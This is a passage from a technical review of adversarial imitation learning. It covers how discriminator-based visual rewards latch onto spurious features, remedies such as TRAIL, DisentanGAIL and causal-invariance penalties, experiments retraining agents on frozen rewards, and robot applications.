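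The constraint requires someone to judge which frames contain no task information. If a skilled demonstrator starts in a better position than the agent, applying the constraint to early frames penalises the discriminator for using a relevant difference. Early frames also exclude spurious features that appear only late in the video, such as a hand reaching in to stop the recording. Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that suitable sets of frames may be impossible to construct for some tasks, but argue that even partial knowledge of what is irrelevant helps.

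### Stopping successful episodes

Early stopping addresses the other part of the problem, which is that task success stops distinguishing the expert from the agent as the agent improves. If successful behaviour rarely appears in the agent's data, a lifted block still reliably indicates the expert, and the discriminator is less likely to rely on other differences.

The rule ends an episode once the discriminator's score has been above the median score of the episode so far for 10 consecutive steps. On three tasks with the Jaco arm, GAIL with this rule reached human performance. A version that stopped according to the true reward did clearly better, but it requires access to that reward, which imitation is supposed to do without. Stopping every episode after a fixed number of steps could also work very well, but the right number differed between tasks, and results on block stacking were very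 sensitive to it.

Early stopping deliberately biases the density ratio. The expert's data include the successful ending, which the agent's data mostly lack, so the goal keeps a high reward even after the agent has learned to reach it. This prevents the flat reward that theory predicts for a perfect imitator. The method suits tasks with a clear moment of success better than walking, where good behaviour has to continue. It also relies on scores that may already be faulty, and it was not enough on the tasks with extra blocks.

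### Whether general regularisation can suffice

Żołna and colleagues argue that no general-purpose regularisation or augmentation can solve the problem in every case. If two explanations fit the data equally well, only an extra assumption can decide between them. A regulariser that erased all information about positions would also erase the position of the red block, which the reward depends on. Strong regularisation could make the problem worse, because a spurious feature is often simpler than the task, as with the faint difference in brightness that a Lipschitz constraint fails to suppress.

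This argument is sound for the gripper. The expert's gripper has one shade in every frame and the agent's has another, so even ten thousand more demonstrations would show the same difference. The information that colour is irrelevant has to be supplied separately.

GAIL fails with the extra blocks because its discriminator overfits to their layout. With unlimited demonstrations, every layout would be equally common in the demonstrations and the agent's data, so the best discriminator would ignore the layout. General methods can reduce this overfitting. Augmentation raised GAIL's return from about 5 to about 30, while spectral normalisation did slightly better than plain GAIL but still failed.

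Agents did better when the discriminator was a tiny network on top of convolutions with fixed random weights, one of the designs Reed and colleagues used. Random features make a layout harder to memorise. Combined with early stopping, they beat behavioural cloning on the task with extra blocks, although the agents eventually overfitted and stayed below TRAIL. Unstructured regularisation therefore helped considerably, though less than TRAIL's constraint, so the claim that it cannot prevent this kind of memorisation is too strong.

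TRAIL itself depends on augmentation, a general method. Without it, TRAIL's return with the extra blocks fell from about 180 to about 10. One likely reason is that TRAIL's constraint covers only early frames, so the discriminator can memorise the expert's later images pixel by pixel unless augmentation keeps changing them.

### Different cameras and colours

The TRAIL experiments kept the camera and the scene nearly the same. When the expert's videos come from another camera or another room, almost every frame shows where it came from. The usual remedy is a domain-invariant discriminator, where a "domain" is the setting in which the images were recorded.

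Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, split the discriminator into a feature extractor and two classifiers. One classifier predicts whether the behaviour is the expert's, from the features of two frames four steps apart. The other predicts which domain a single frame comes from. The feature extractor trains to reduce

$$L_{\text{behaviour}}-\lambda L_{\text{domain}},$$

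so it keeps what helps the behaviour classifier and removes what helps the domain classifier. In practice, the network flips the sign of the domain classifier's gradient on its way back to the features, a technique called gradient reversal.

This also requires videos of unskilled behaviour in the expert's domain. If that domain contained only expert videos, the labels "expert" and "expert's domain" would apply to the same frames, so removing information about the domain would also remove information about expertise.

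The method learned reasonable policies on three simple tasks. In two, the camera angles differed by about 40 degrees, and in the third, a pendulum, the pole had a different colour. Performance was much worse on all three without the domain classifier. Setting $\lambda$ too low left domain information in the features, and setting it too high destroyed information needed for the reward. The method failed on the pendulum task when Stadie and colleagues changed the camera angle. They attribute this failure to the domain-invariant features containing too little information.

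Żołna and colleagues found that this method did not adequately prevent spurious associations in their own tasks. This is unsurprising for the extra blocks, since the expert and the agent share a domain and the layouts that distinguish them vary between episodes.

### Limiting the information about the source

*Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* argues that removing all information about the domain is too strict. In the discriminator's training data, every expert frame comes from one domain and every agent frame from the other. If the expert makes more progress on the task than the agent, any feature that shows progress also contains information about the domain.

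The paper's method, DisentanGAIL, therefore limits this information instead of eliminating it. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. A label with two equally likely values carries 1 bit. DisentanGAIL limits the information that each frame's encoding contains about the frame's source to less than 1 bit (0.99 in practice). It also uses videos of random behaviour from both domains. These videos should show equal progress on the task, so the limit for them is almost zero (0.001).

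The limit of 0.99 bits is loose enough to allow a nearly perfect spurious feature, since a feature that predicts the source correctly 99.9% of the time carries slightly less than that. The penalty stays active below the limit and weakens only when the estimate drops under half of it, but a feature carrying half a bit would still predict the source correctly about 89% of the time. The videos of random behaviour therefore provide a much stricter test of what is irrelevant, and in that respect they resemble TRAIL's constraining sets.

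The table shows scores on two tasks, from 0 (random behaviour) to 1 (the expert), for identical domains and for domains that differed only in appearance.

| Discriminator | Reacher, identical | Reacher, new appearance | Pendulum, identical | Pendulum, new appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction on domain information | 0.99 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 0.68 |
| Third-person imitation | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
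| DisentanGAIL with a domain classifier instead | 0.89 | 0.55 | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| DisentanGAIL | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 0.89 |

With no restriction, changing only the appearance in Reacher cut the score from 0.99 to 0.20, which is direct evidence that irrelevant visual differences do harm. DisentanGAIL recovered most of the loss, but it scored 0.59 in the same setting without the videos of random behaviour. These are the best scores reached during training, so they would not show a later collapse.

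An encoder can also satisfy the constraint without removing the information. DisentanGAIL estimates mutual information with another neural network, and the encoder may store domain information in a form that this network fails to detect, which the paper calls "domain information disguising". To prevent this, DisentanGAIL trains two estimators, uses the higher estimate, and applies spectral normalisation to the part of the discriminator that scores the encodings.

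Even so, the learned features seem to retain some domain information. *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning with Visual Observation* (Choi, Chae and colleagues, 2023) plotted the features that third-person imitation and DisentanGAIL learned when the expert's arm had two links and the agent's had three. Features of random behaviour from the two domains should have overlapped, but under third-person imitation they formed separate groups. DisentanGAIL's features for the agent's random behaviour were far from those for the expert's behaviour, although some random movements should resemble the expert's. On two tasks, agents trained with the older methods improved at first and then got steadily worse. Żołna and colleagues' mechanism would produce this pattern, but so can other kinds of instability.

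Choi and colleagues use separate encoders for domain and behaviour. Their network combines the expert's behaviour with the agent's domain to generate an image of the expert in the agent's setting, then encodes that image and checks that the behaviour features have not changed. On a Reacher task where the expert had three links and the agent two, the basic adversarial features gave a return of −10.7, and adding all the consistency checks raised it to −2.6. The drawback is that the system has many losses to balance.

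In *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trace the leftover domain information to the use of frame sequences, which are harder to align across domains than single frames. Their method removes domain information from each frame, then evaluates sequences of the cleaned features. It also gives later expert frames higher labels, from 0.5 at the start of a demonstration to 1 at the end, so that the reward rises towards the goal. This adds the assumption that later frames are better.

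### Matching the remedy to the difference

Augmentation works best when it imitates the actual difference between the two sets of images. *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis, 2024) extended LAIfO to videos whose lighting or colours differ from those in the agent's images. Its method, C-LAIfO, trains the encoder by applying a contrastive loss like CAIL's to randomly altered frame sequences.

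When only the lighting differed, C-LAIfO with random changes of brightness scored 895. LAIfO with the same augmentation scored 65, DisentanGAIL 28 and PatchAIL 18. C-LAIfO performed poorly without augmentation and with a broad mixture of brightness, colour and geometric changes. These results support Żołna and colleagues' argument about consistent differences, because the successful version had knowledge of what was irrelevant built into it. On a harder test with several differences at once, C-LAIfO scored only 509, with large variation between runs.

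Giammarino and colleagues also found that augmenting the discriminator's own input reduced performance, whereas Żołna and colleagues considered this augmentation essential. A likely reason is that C-LAIfO's encoder already trains on augmented images, while TRAIL's discriminator learns from pixels and has to become robust by itself.

Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, remove much of the appearance before any network receives the images. They compare the logarithm of each pixel's brightness in two successive frames and record +1 for a large enough increase, −1 for a large enough decrease and 0 otherwise. If a lamp makes everything twice as bright in both frames, the factor cancels:

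$$\log(2I_t)-\log(2I_{t-1})=\log I_t-\log I_{t-1}.$$

After 500,000 training steps, the newer method scored 898 on the test with the full set of differences, compared with 203 for C-LAIfO. With a different background, the scores were 858 and 441, and with a different floor, they were 603 and 123. In four tests with a simulated robot hand, the agents also received a sparse true reward. C-LAIfO scored higher on one of these, opening a door under changed lighting, with 150 to the newer method's 111.

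Ramazzina and colleagues note that the method may fail when appearance matters to the task. One such task could be lifting the red block and leaving the blue one, since the signs contain little information about colour. The method would probably not stop a discriminator from memorising block layouts either. It shifts one frame by a pixel before comparing it with another so that the edges of motionless objects stay visible, and those edges show where the blocks are.

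### Penalties for features that vary between settings

A causal-invariance penalty needs no list of irrelevant features. It assumes that a genuine sign of expert behaviour works equally well in every setting, whereas a spurious one works better in some settings than in others. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, applied the idea to discriminators. For each setting $e$, the loss is

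$$\mathcal L_e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{d\omega}\,\mathcal L_e(\omega f)\Big|_{\omega=1}\right)^2,$$

where $f$ is the logit and $\mathcal L_e$ the ordinary classification loss. The derivative asks whether the logits would fit this particular setting better if they were all a little larger or smaller.

Suppose a feature identifies the expert correctly 90% of the time in one laboratory and 60% in another. Its average accuracy is 75%, so the best logits for the combined data are $\pm\log 3$, or about $\pm1.10$. These are too small for the first laboratory and too large for the second, so the derivatives of the two laboratories' losses with respect to a scale factor on the logits are −0.165 and +0.165. The penalty squares each derivative, which adds $0.027\lambda$ to the loss for each laboratory. If the feature were right 75% of the time in both laboratories, both derivatives would be zero and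 there would be no penalty.

If a batch mixes data from the two laboratories evenly, the derivatives cancel and the penalty disappears, so the data have to vary between batches or be kept separate by setting. The penalty also misses a gripper that is dark in every demonstration, because the relation between the gripper's color and the label never changes. The penalty is therefore better suited to the quirks of individual demonstrators than to a fixed difference between the expert's robot and the agent's.

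Ovinnikov and Buhmann tested their penalty on body states and left images to future work. On Ant, a four-legged walker, with an off-policy algorithm, the penalty raised GAIL's return from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304. An ordinary gradient penalty gave 3,292. On HalfCheetah with PPO, the ordinary gradient penalty did better, with a return of 4,118 compared with 2,788 for their penalty.

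These walking tasks had no deliberately added spurious feature, so the improvements may come from regularisation in general. Only one test was designed to vary the settings. It was a navigation task in which each expert passed through a different intermediate point, and its results were mixed. Ovinnikov and Buhmann report a consistent benefit, but GAIL's best average in that test came from a version without the penalty.

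### How often ordinary videos contain such features

Deliberately changing the gripper's colour shows that a spurious feature can ruin a reward, but it doesn't measure how common such features are when nobody adds them.

Żołna and colleagues also tested four manipulation tasks without adding irrelevant visual differences. TRAIL reached the expert's level on all of them, while GAIL with early stopping always did worse and failed completely at inserting one block into another. The two methods differ only in TRAIL's constraint, which acts only when the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly. The gap in performance suggests that even these controlled simulations contained irrelevant differences that the discriminator could use. Żołna and colleagues suspect that these were differences in object positions, but they did not repeat the test with matched layouts on these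 tasks.

By contrast, DisentanGAIL's unrestricted discriminator scored 0.99 on Reacher when the two domains were identical. Even a visible difference can sometimes be harmless. In Giammarino and colleagues' hammering task, plain LAIfO scored 181 under changed lighting, compared with 184 for the expert, though it also learned from a sparse true reward.

Recent work on distractors mostly concerns parts of the system other than the learned reward. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) uses the Distracting Control Suite, which plays natural videos behind a simulated body, changes the body's colour and moves the camera during an episode, but it does not study learned rewards. *What Matters, When?* (2026) reviews evidence that robot policies trained by behavioural cloning also pick up spurious correlations, so switching to cloning would not necessarily avoid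 the problem, even though cloning coped well with Żołna and colleagues' extra blocks.

TRAIL's constraining sets suggest a simple way to measure irrelevant visual differences in ordinary data. A researcher could train a classifier to distinguish expert from agent episodes using only their early frames, then test it on new episodes. Accuracy well above 50% would show a consistent difference before the task begins. The test would miss memorised layouts, which don't carry over to new episodes, so detecting those would still require held-out demonstrations. No published study appears to have run these checks across a broad range of real demonstration videos.

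## Tests with a frozen reward or a changed environment

In nearly all the experiments so far, the discriminator kept training alongside the agent, so it could correct its errors as the agent's behaviour exposed them. A stricter test is to train a new agent from scratch on a frozen copy of the reward network.

The frozen reward has to rank a new agent's poor early attempts sensibly, and no update will correct it if the agent later finds behaviour that scores too highly. A network that has learned only to distinguish the expert from one particular agent should misrank the early attempts and overrate some of the later behaviour.

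A frozen reward can still pass this test without describing the goal. If it is high along the expert's usual path and low elsewhere, a new agent can learn to follow that path. Researchers can rule this out by changing the environment, for instance by moving a wall to block the path.

Many papers report an easier experiment, which runs the old agent's policy in the new environment without further training. Suppose a walker trained on a rough floor falls on ice. Its policy has failed, but the learned reward may still be high for upright forward motion, and a new agent trained on the ice with that reward might learn to walk there. Testing the reward therefore requires retraining. It also requires a control agent trained on the true reward in the same environment, because the new agent might fail only because the task has become too hard.

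### AIRL in a new maze and a new body

Fu and colleagues ran such tests on AIRL. The smallest used a random task with 16 states and four actions, in which the agent earned 1 for any action in one particular state. A reward network that depended only on the state recovered the true reward up to a constant. One that also depended on the action recovered a shaped version. After the researchers changed where each action led, the state-only reward still produced the best policy, while the other produced a policy only slightly better than random behaviour.

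Two larger tests followed. In a maze, the agent had to pass a wall on the left during reward learning and on the right afterwards. In the other, the researchers shrank and disabled two front legs of the four-legged Ant, which then had to turn and crawl on its hind legs.

| Used in the changed environment | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| New agent, true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| New agent, AIRL reward from states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
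| New agent, AIRL reward from states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL's old policy, no retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

The state-only reward did almost as well as the true reward in the maze. On Ant it reached 41% of the true reward's score, enough for the body to crawl forwards. The reward that included actions encouraged the old path through the maze, which was now blocked.

All these experiments used state vectors, such as positions and joint angles, rather than images. The last row of the table reflects only GAIL's policy, because Fu and colleagues considered GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward and did not train a new agent on it.

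The maze result may not be easy to reproduce. In the similar maze that Gleave and colleagues used to test EPIC, a new agent trained on a state-only AIRL reward did far worse than one trained on the true reward. Leaving actions out of the reward can also weaken imitation in the original environment. On unmodified HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 892 with the state-only reward and 1,840 with the unrestricted one.

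### Rewards from varied demonstrators

In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) retrained agents on a wider range of frozen rewards, including plain GAIL discriminators. They used a causal-invariance penalty, which discourages features whose relation to the "expert" label varies between demonstrators. Ovinnikov and Buhmann had earlier tested this penalty only on agents trained together with the discriminator.

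In a small grid world, the demonstrators took three routes to the same corner, one much more often than the others. A non-adversarial method without the penalty learned a reward that overfitted the recorded routes. With the penalty, the reward reflected the different routes, which should make it more useful if an obstacle blocks one of them.

The adversarial experiments used simulated bodies, with ten demonstrations for each. To vary the demonstrations, the researchers added random noise to the expert's action with probability 0.3 at each step. This noise is a limited substitute for real diversity, since people differ in habits and aims as well as in accidental errors.

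The researchers then froze each reward, changed the body's physical properties and trained a new policy for a million steps. The table gives the true returns after a change in body mass. "Smoothness" means a Lipschitz penalty.

| Frozen reward | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, no penalty | −746 | 328 | 1,638 | 886 | 123 |
| GAIL, smoothness | 221 | 553 | 1,832 | 1,404 | 77 |
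| GAIL, invariance | 230 | 1,173 | 2,637 | 2,366 | 550 |
| AIRL, no penalty | 581 | −3 | 78 | 2,046 | 4,452 |
| AIRL, smoothness | 1,194 | 3,388 | 3,383 | 4,389 | 1,789 |
| AIRL, invariance | 1,880 | 4,163 | 3,335 | 4,478 | 5,108 |
| Expert | 3,168 | 3,565 | 3,120 | 4,341 | 4,774 |

The first row shows that a reused GAIL discriminator is a poor reward but still carries some useful signal. On HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length and survival earns nothing extra, the new agent reached 20% of the expert's return. On Hopper it reached about half, although a bonus for staying upright could explain part of that. On the other three bodies it reached less than 10%.

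AIRL's rewards did better overall, but without a penalty they failed completely on Walker2d and Hopper. The smoothness penalty alone brought AIRL close to the expert or above it on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, so the main problem there may have been a reward that changed too abruptly, rather than demonstrators' quirks. The invariance penalty had a clearer advantage on Ant and Humanoid. But the researchers chose its strength separately for each environment, and they list the lack of an automatic way to do this as the method's main limitation.

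The penalty had no significant effect on the agents that trained alongside the discriminator, but it often made a large difference to new agents. The original agent can therefore score equally well with two rewards that differ greatly when used to train new agents. The evidence on joint training conflicts, since Ovinnikov and Buhmann had reported clear gains there. Both studies used state vectors.

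### Image tests of the old policy

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) introduced the most systematic image-based test of changed environments. In its eight tasks, a small robot with a gripper moves between coloured blocks and goal regions on a flat surface. In one task, the robot has to push every block that matches a region's colour into that region.

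People recorded ten demonstrations of each task from a single starting arrangement. The test versions change one thing at a time, such as the positions, colours or shapes of the blocks, or the friction and motor strength. The networks received stacks of four colour frames, each 96×96 pixels. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are averages over all tasks.

| Method | Original | Small shifts | New layout | New colours | New shapes |
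|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| GAIL without augmentation | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Agents trained with GAIL coped with new shapes but mostly failed with new layouts and colours. Some stopped moving or went the wrong way when a block had an unfamiliar colour. In one task, the agent drove in much the same forward arc wherever it started.

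Toyer and colleagues ran the already trained policies in the test versions and did not retrain agents on GAIL's discriminator, so a low score could come from a bad reward or a bad policy. The fixed arc is a failure of the policy. Behavioural cloning, which has no reward network, did even worse on new layouts, so an overfitted policy is enough to explain GAIL's low scores there.

The reward may have failed as well. During training, the expert and the agent saw blocks of the same colours, so the discriminator could not tell the two apart by colour alone, and its loss did not constrain how it scored blocks of other colours. Augmenting the training images with colour changes might have helped, but Toyer and colleagues found that this had little benefit on tasks where colour was irrelevant.

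*An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (Chen, Toyer et al., 2022) tested GAIL on Procgen games, with separate levels for training and testing. Both methods in the table used augmentation, but GAIL applied it only to its discriminator.

| Game | Cloning, training levels | Cloning, new levels | GAIL, training levels | GAIL, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 8.1 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
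| Fruitbot | 18.3 | 13.7 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Jumper | 8.1 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Miner | 9.8 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The cloned policies scored lower on new levels than on the training levels, which is a failure of transfer. GAIL's agents were already poor on the training levels, so their low scores on new ones don't measure transfer. They may have done poorly in training because the discriminator gave a bad reward, or because they failed to learn from a reasonable one. Training an agent on the true reward for the same number of steps would help distinguish these explanations.

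One of their comparisons does isolate the reward network. On Finger Spin, GAIL scored 868 with augmentation and 0 without it. The policy received unaltered images in both cases, so the difference must come from the discriminator. When Chen and colleagues initialised both the policy and the discriminator with an image encoder trained to predict the next frame, GAIL's score on CoinRun's training levels rose from 3.3 to 5.9, but either network could have caused this improvement.

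### A reward learned on a few game levels

The closest existing test to retraining on video is in *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov, 2020), which studied games where a program creates a new level for every episode. For example, a game with 1 to 10 objects and 1 to 6 enemies has 60 possible combinations, and three demonstrations cover at most three of them. A discriminator could then recognise most of the agent's episodes by counting objects and enemies, regardless of how the agent plays.

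Sestini and colleagues' method, DE-AIRL, trains the agent only on the levels in the demonstrations, so the discriminator can't use the level to distinguish the agent's data from the demonstrations. The matched starting layouts in Żołna and colleagues' experiments served the same purpose. Sestini and colleagues then froze the reward and used it to train a new PPO agent on the full game, where new levels keep appearing.

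The reward network used convolutions and leaky ReLUs, and a separate network learned the shaping term, as in AIRL. In MultiRoom, a game about finding a goal through connected rooms, a frozen reward learned from 40 levels with one demonstration each was enough to train a new agent to nearly the expert's level. With 30 levels, the original agent did well on those levels, but the frozen reward was not useful on the full game.

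Matching the levels meant that far fewer demonstrations were needed. When the discriminator trained on the full game from the start, even 100 demonstrations were too few in all four tasks. With 1,000, the agents came close to the expert in MultiRoom and did about as well as DE-AIRL's agents in two of the other three tasks.

| Agent tested on the full game | MultiRoom | Potions | Maze | Ranged attack |
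|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agent, frozen DE-AIRL reward | 12.19 | 3.78 | 141.87 | 2.30 |
| GAIL's old policy, same number of levels | 9.00 | 1.71 | 33.77 | 1.01 |
| GAIL's old policy, 100 levels | 9.21 | 2.38 | 66.00 | 1.11 |

The comparison with GAIL is uneven because DE-AIRL's new agent was trained on the full game, while GAIL's policy was trained only on the demonstration levels. Sestini and colleagues considered GAIL's discriminator unsuitable for retraining an agent and did not try it, so the table does not show which method learned the better reward.

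The DE-AIRL researchers attribute the method's success to its separate shaping network. Agents trained without it did worse in some tasks, but the researchers measured this on the demonstration levels during joint training. The result shows that the shaping network helped adversarial training, not whether it made the reward reusable.

The inputs were maps that labelled each tile as a wall, a door or some other object, rather than video frames, so the network did not have to recognise objects under different lighting or from different angles. The discriminator also needed the expert's actions. The experiment is good evidence that a convolutional reward can carry over to new layouts when the input already identifies the objects. *Policy Fusion for Adaptive and Customizable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) later used the same procedure to train its agents.

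Sestini and colleagues used a version of the reward from earlier in training rather than the final one, which might have been overfitted. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers froze a simulated humanoid's policy at various stages of training and continued to train the discriminator. The discriminator's outputs on the frozen policy's motions varied widely, and their range differed greatly between stages. A failed retraining test may therefore result from freezing the reward at a bad time. The discriminator's inputs in this experiment, too, were motion states, not images.

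### Success and failure as labels

Changing the discriminator's labels can make its reward easier to reuse. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) labels episodes by whether they succeeded instead of whether they came from the expert. As the agent improves, its successful episodes join the expert's as positive examples, and the labels still separate success from failure.

For tasks with several stages, such as gripping an object and then moving it, DrS trains one discriminator per stage. If the agent has reached stage $k$, its reward for the new state $s'$ is

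$$R(s')=k+\tfrac13\tanh\big(f_k(s')\big),$$

where $f_k$ is the output of that stage's discriminator. The tanh function keeps the second term between −1/3 and 1/3. Rewards in stage 1 therefore stay below 1.33 and those in stage 2 above 1.67, so moving to the next stage always pays.

Mu and colleagues learned a reward for picking up and placing 74 objects, then used it to train new agents on 1,600 other objects. These agents did about as well as agents trained with a hand-written reward. The same was true for turning faucets, where they learned the reward on 10 faucets and tested it on 50. A reward learned with GAIL was not reusable, even when GAIL received the same information about stages.

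DrS needs much more information than an expert's videos provide. Someone has to define the stages and a test for success, and the new agent still receives the stage number as part of its reward. With only one stage, the learned reward failed to train new agents, so the success label alone was not enough. But agents rewarded with only the stage number had limited success, which shows that the discriminators also helped. DrS also works with point clouds, which describe a scene as points in space, but this doesn't show that it works with ordinary video.

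### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a new agent from scratch on a frozen discriminator that learned to distinguish an expert's video frames from an agent's. The MAGICAL benchmark would suit this experiment because it has images, human demonstrations and separate tests for each kind of change. Its episodes also have a fixed length, so an agent can't collect more reward just by surviving longer.

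The experiment could work as follows:

1. Train an agent and a discriminator on the original version of each task, using only the frames of the demonstrations.
2. Freeze copies of the discriminator from several stages of training, chosen by a rule that does not use the true score.
3. Train new agents from scratch on each copy, first in the original setting and then in settings with new colours, layouts or dynamics.
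4. In each setting, also train one agent on the true score and another on an untrained reward network, and run the old policy without retraining.

MAGICAL scores whole episodes, so the agent trained on the true score would receive a reward only at the end of each episode, unless the researchers wrote a denser one. Running the experiment with and without relational blocks would also show whether the blocks make a learned reward more reusable or only help the first agent.

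The results would be informative wherever the agent trained on the true score succeeds and the one with the untrained network fails.

| New agent in the original setting | New agent in changed settings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The reward follows the task across the changes tested |
| Succeeds | Fails with new colours | The reward depends on irrelevant appearance |
| Succeeds | Fails with new layouts | The reward favours the expert's particular positions or path |
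| Succeeds | Fails with new dynamics | The reward probably includes shaping tied to the old dynamics |
| Fails | Fails | The reward guided the old agent but does not describe the task well enough to train a new one |

Testing the old policy in the changed environment would show whether retraining was necessary. If that policy also succeeds, the change was too small to distinguish the goal from the behaviour the agent had already learned.

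If new agents fail even in the original setting, researchers could continue training the old agent on the frozen reward. If its true score stayed stable or rose, that would suggest that the reward is accurate near the expert's behaviour and misleading only for untrained agents. A falling score would mean that the reward is wrong even near the expert's behaviour, and that only constant updates to the reward had kept the old agent from getting worse.

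## Visual rewards on robots and under strong optimisation

A robot's reward network can learn from images of a finished task instead of videos of an expert performing it. This network, called a success classifier, outputs the probability that an image shows success. In the simplest version, researchers train it once on images of success and failure, then use its output as a fixed reward.

A fixed classifier is easy to exploit, because its training pictures show only the failures someone thought to include. Suppose the task is to push a mug onto a coaster, and no training picture shows the arm blocking the camera. The classifier's output for such a picture is arbitrary, and if it is high, the agent learns to block the camera.

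### Classifiers that train on the agent's frames

In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) keep training the classifier, using the agent's own frames as examples of failure. This makes the classifier a discriminator whose positive examples are images of success instead of expert videos. If blocking the camera earns a high reward, the agent does it more often, which adds more of those frames to the failure examples and lowers their score.

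This mislabels the agent's real successes as failures, but balanced training batches limit the damage. Suppose half of each batch consists of success pictures, and a fraction $q$ of the agent's frames show success and look like those pictures. The best classifier's output for a successful frame is then

$$D^*=\frac{1}{1+q}.$$

The output for a success falls from 1 to 0.5 as $q$ rises from 0 to 1, while the output for a clear failure stays at 0. Success therefore always gets a higher reward than failure, provided the two sets of pictures differ in nothing else.

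*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) added labels from a user. From time to time, the robot shows the user the recent image that the classifier scores highest and asks whether it shows success. These images are the most useful to label because the agent is most likely to exploit false positives among them. The user labels only a tiny fraction of the images.

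With this method, a real robot arm learned from camera images to push objects into place, drape a cloth and put a book on a shelf, practising each task for one to four hours. This is good evidence that a visual reward can work on a real robot if it keeps learning from the agent's attempts. But the user supplied information that an expert's videos do not contain.

### Joint angles and keypoints instead of pixels

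Adversarial imitation on robots in 2025 and 2026 often gives the discriminator inputs other than pixels. Pixels are still an option, since Han and colleagues' robot arms learned their reward from camera images. But when a person gives the demonstration, the human hand looks different from the robot's metal gripper in every frame.

In *Manipulate as Human*, Ma, Tian and Gao (2025) used five video clips of two people to teach a robot arm to hammer a nail. Each clip was less than a second long. Software located the hip, elbow, wrist and hand in each frame, along with points marked on the hammer. Ma and colleagues matched the body points to parts of the robot and gave the discriminator only the orientations of the joints and the tool at two successive steps. They chose a few important points because these transfer more easily from a human body to a robot's.

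The discriminator's target output was 1 for human motion and −1 for the agent's. The resulting style reward was

$$r^{\text{style}}=\max\big[0,\;1-\tfrac14(D-1)^2\big],$$

so outputs of 1, 0 and −1 earned 1, 0.75 and 0. The total reward gave this a weight of 0.4 and a hand-written task reward a weight of 0.6. The task reward depended on the hammer's distance from the nail and the force of the blow. This combination is called adversarial motion priors. Ma and colleagues adopted it after noting that GAIL alone does less well on high-dimensional tasks.

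In simulation, the style reward made the arm swing the hammer back first, as people do, and the arm hit the nail with 69% more impulse than without it. A real Kinova arm also hammered a nail, but all the measurements come from the simulator. The experiment doesn't test whether a discriminator can convey the goal by itself, because a hand-written reward specified the goal and the discriminator shaped only how the arm moved.

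Even with appearance removed, a discriminator can recognise a human expert by irrelevant differences in motion, however well the robot does the task. For example, a person can reach faster and tilt further than a robot. The agent cannot remove these differences, just as it could not remove the difference in gripper colour in the TRAIL experiments.

*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem in a four-legged robot that had to walk to an object and pick it up. A person recorded 30 demonstrations with a hand-held device. The device did not record robot actions, so the method builds on GAIfO.

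A second network learns to reconstruct the robot's own movements. If it reconstructs a demonstrated movement with a small error $e$, the robot has probably done something similar, so the movement is feasible. The discriminator's loss multiplies each expert example by the weight

$$w=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{high}}-e}{\tau_{\text{high}}-\tau_{\text{low}}},\,0,\,1\right).$$

With thresholds of 0.02 and 0.10, an error of 0.04 gives a weight of 0.75, and an error above 0.10 removes the example. The thresholds loosen during training, so that movements the robot has only recently learned can count.

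Takebayashi and colleagues trained the policies in simulation and ran them on a real Unitree Go2. The robot picked up the object in 70–80% of trials, compared with 10–20% for plain GAIfO. Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the gap was similar in simulation (84–88% against 35–42%).

The discriminator in *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) used even less information. It received eight joint positions from a single moment, and its log-odds were the only reward. The agent was a pretrained model with seven billion parameters that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions, and the expert was a better-trained model of the same kind. In simulation, the agent's success rate at putting an object on a plate rose from 26.2% to 76.6%. A rival method reached 81.6% with a fifth of the practice, but it needed the expert model's action probabilities, which a commercial system might not provide.

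In an early version, the discriminator also received actions and reached an accuracy of about 99.8%, but the agent did not improve. A weaker discriminator did not help either. Success rose to 68.8% only after the discriminator received only joint positions, the reward was changed in several other ways, and the policy's learning rate was made much higher. An agent trained on random noise briefly reached 42% success during practice, so a temporary peak is poor evidence that a reward works.

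A reward computed only from joint positions does not depend on where the object or the plate is, so an arm in the right pose over an empty patch of table earns the same reward as one over the plate. In one episode, the agent put the object on the plate, then picked it up and took it away. Zhu and Wang describe their reward as measuring similarity to the teacher rather than success. These systems show that adversarial rewards are useful in robotics, but are weak evidence about convolutional discriminators, which must first find the robot and the objects in the image.

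### A frozen reward and the wrong drawer

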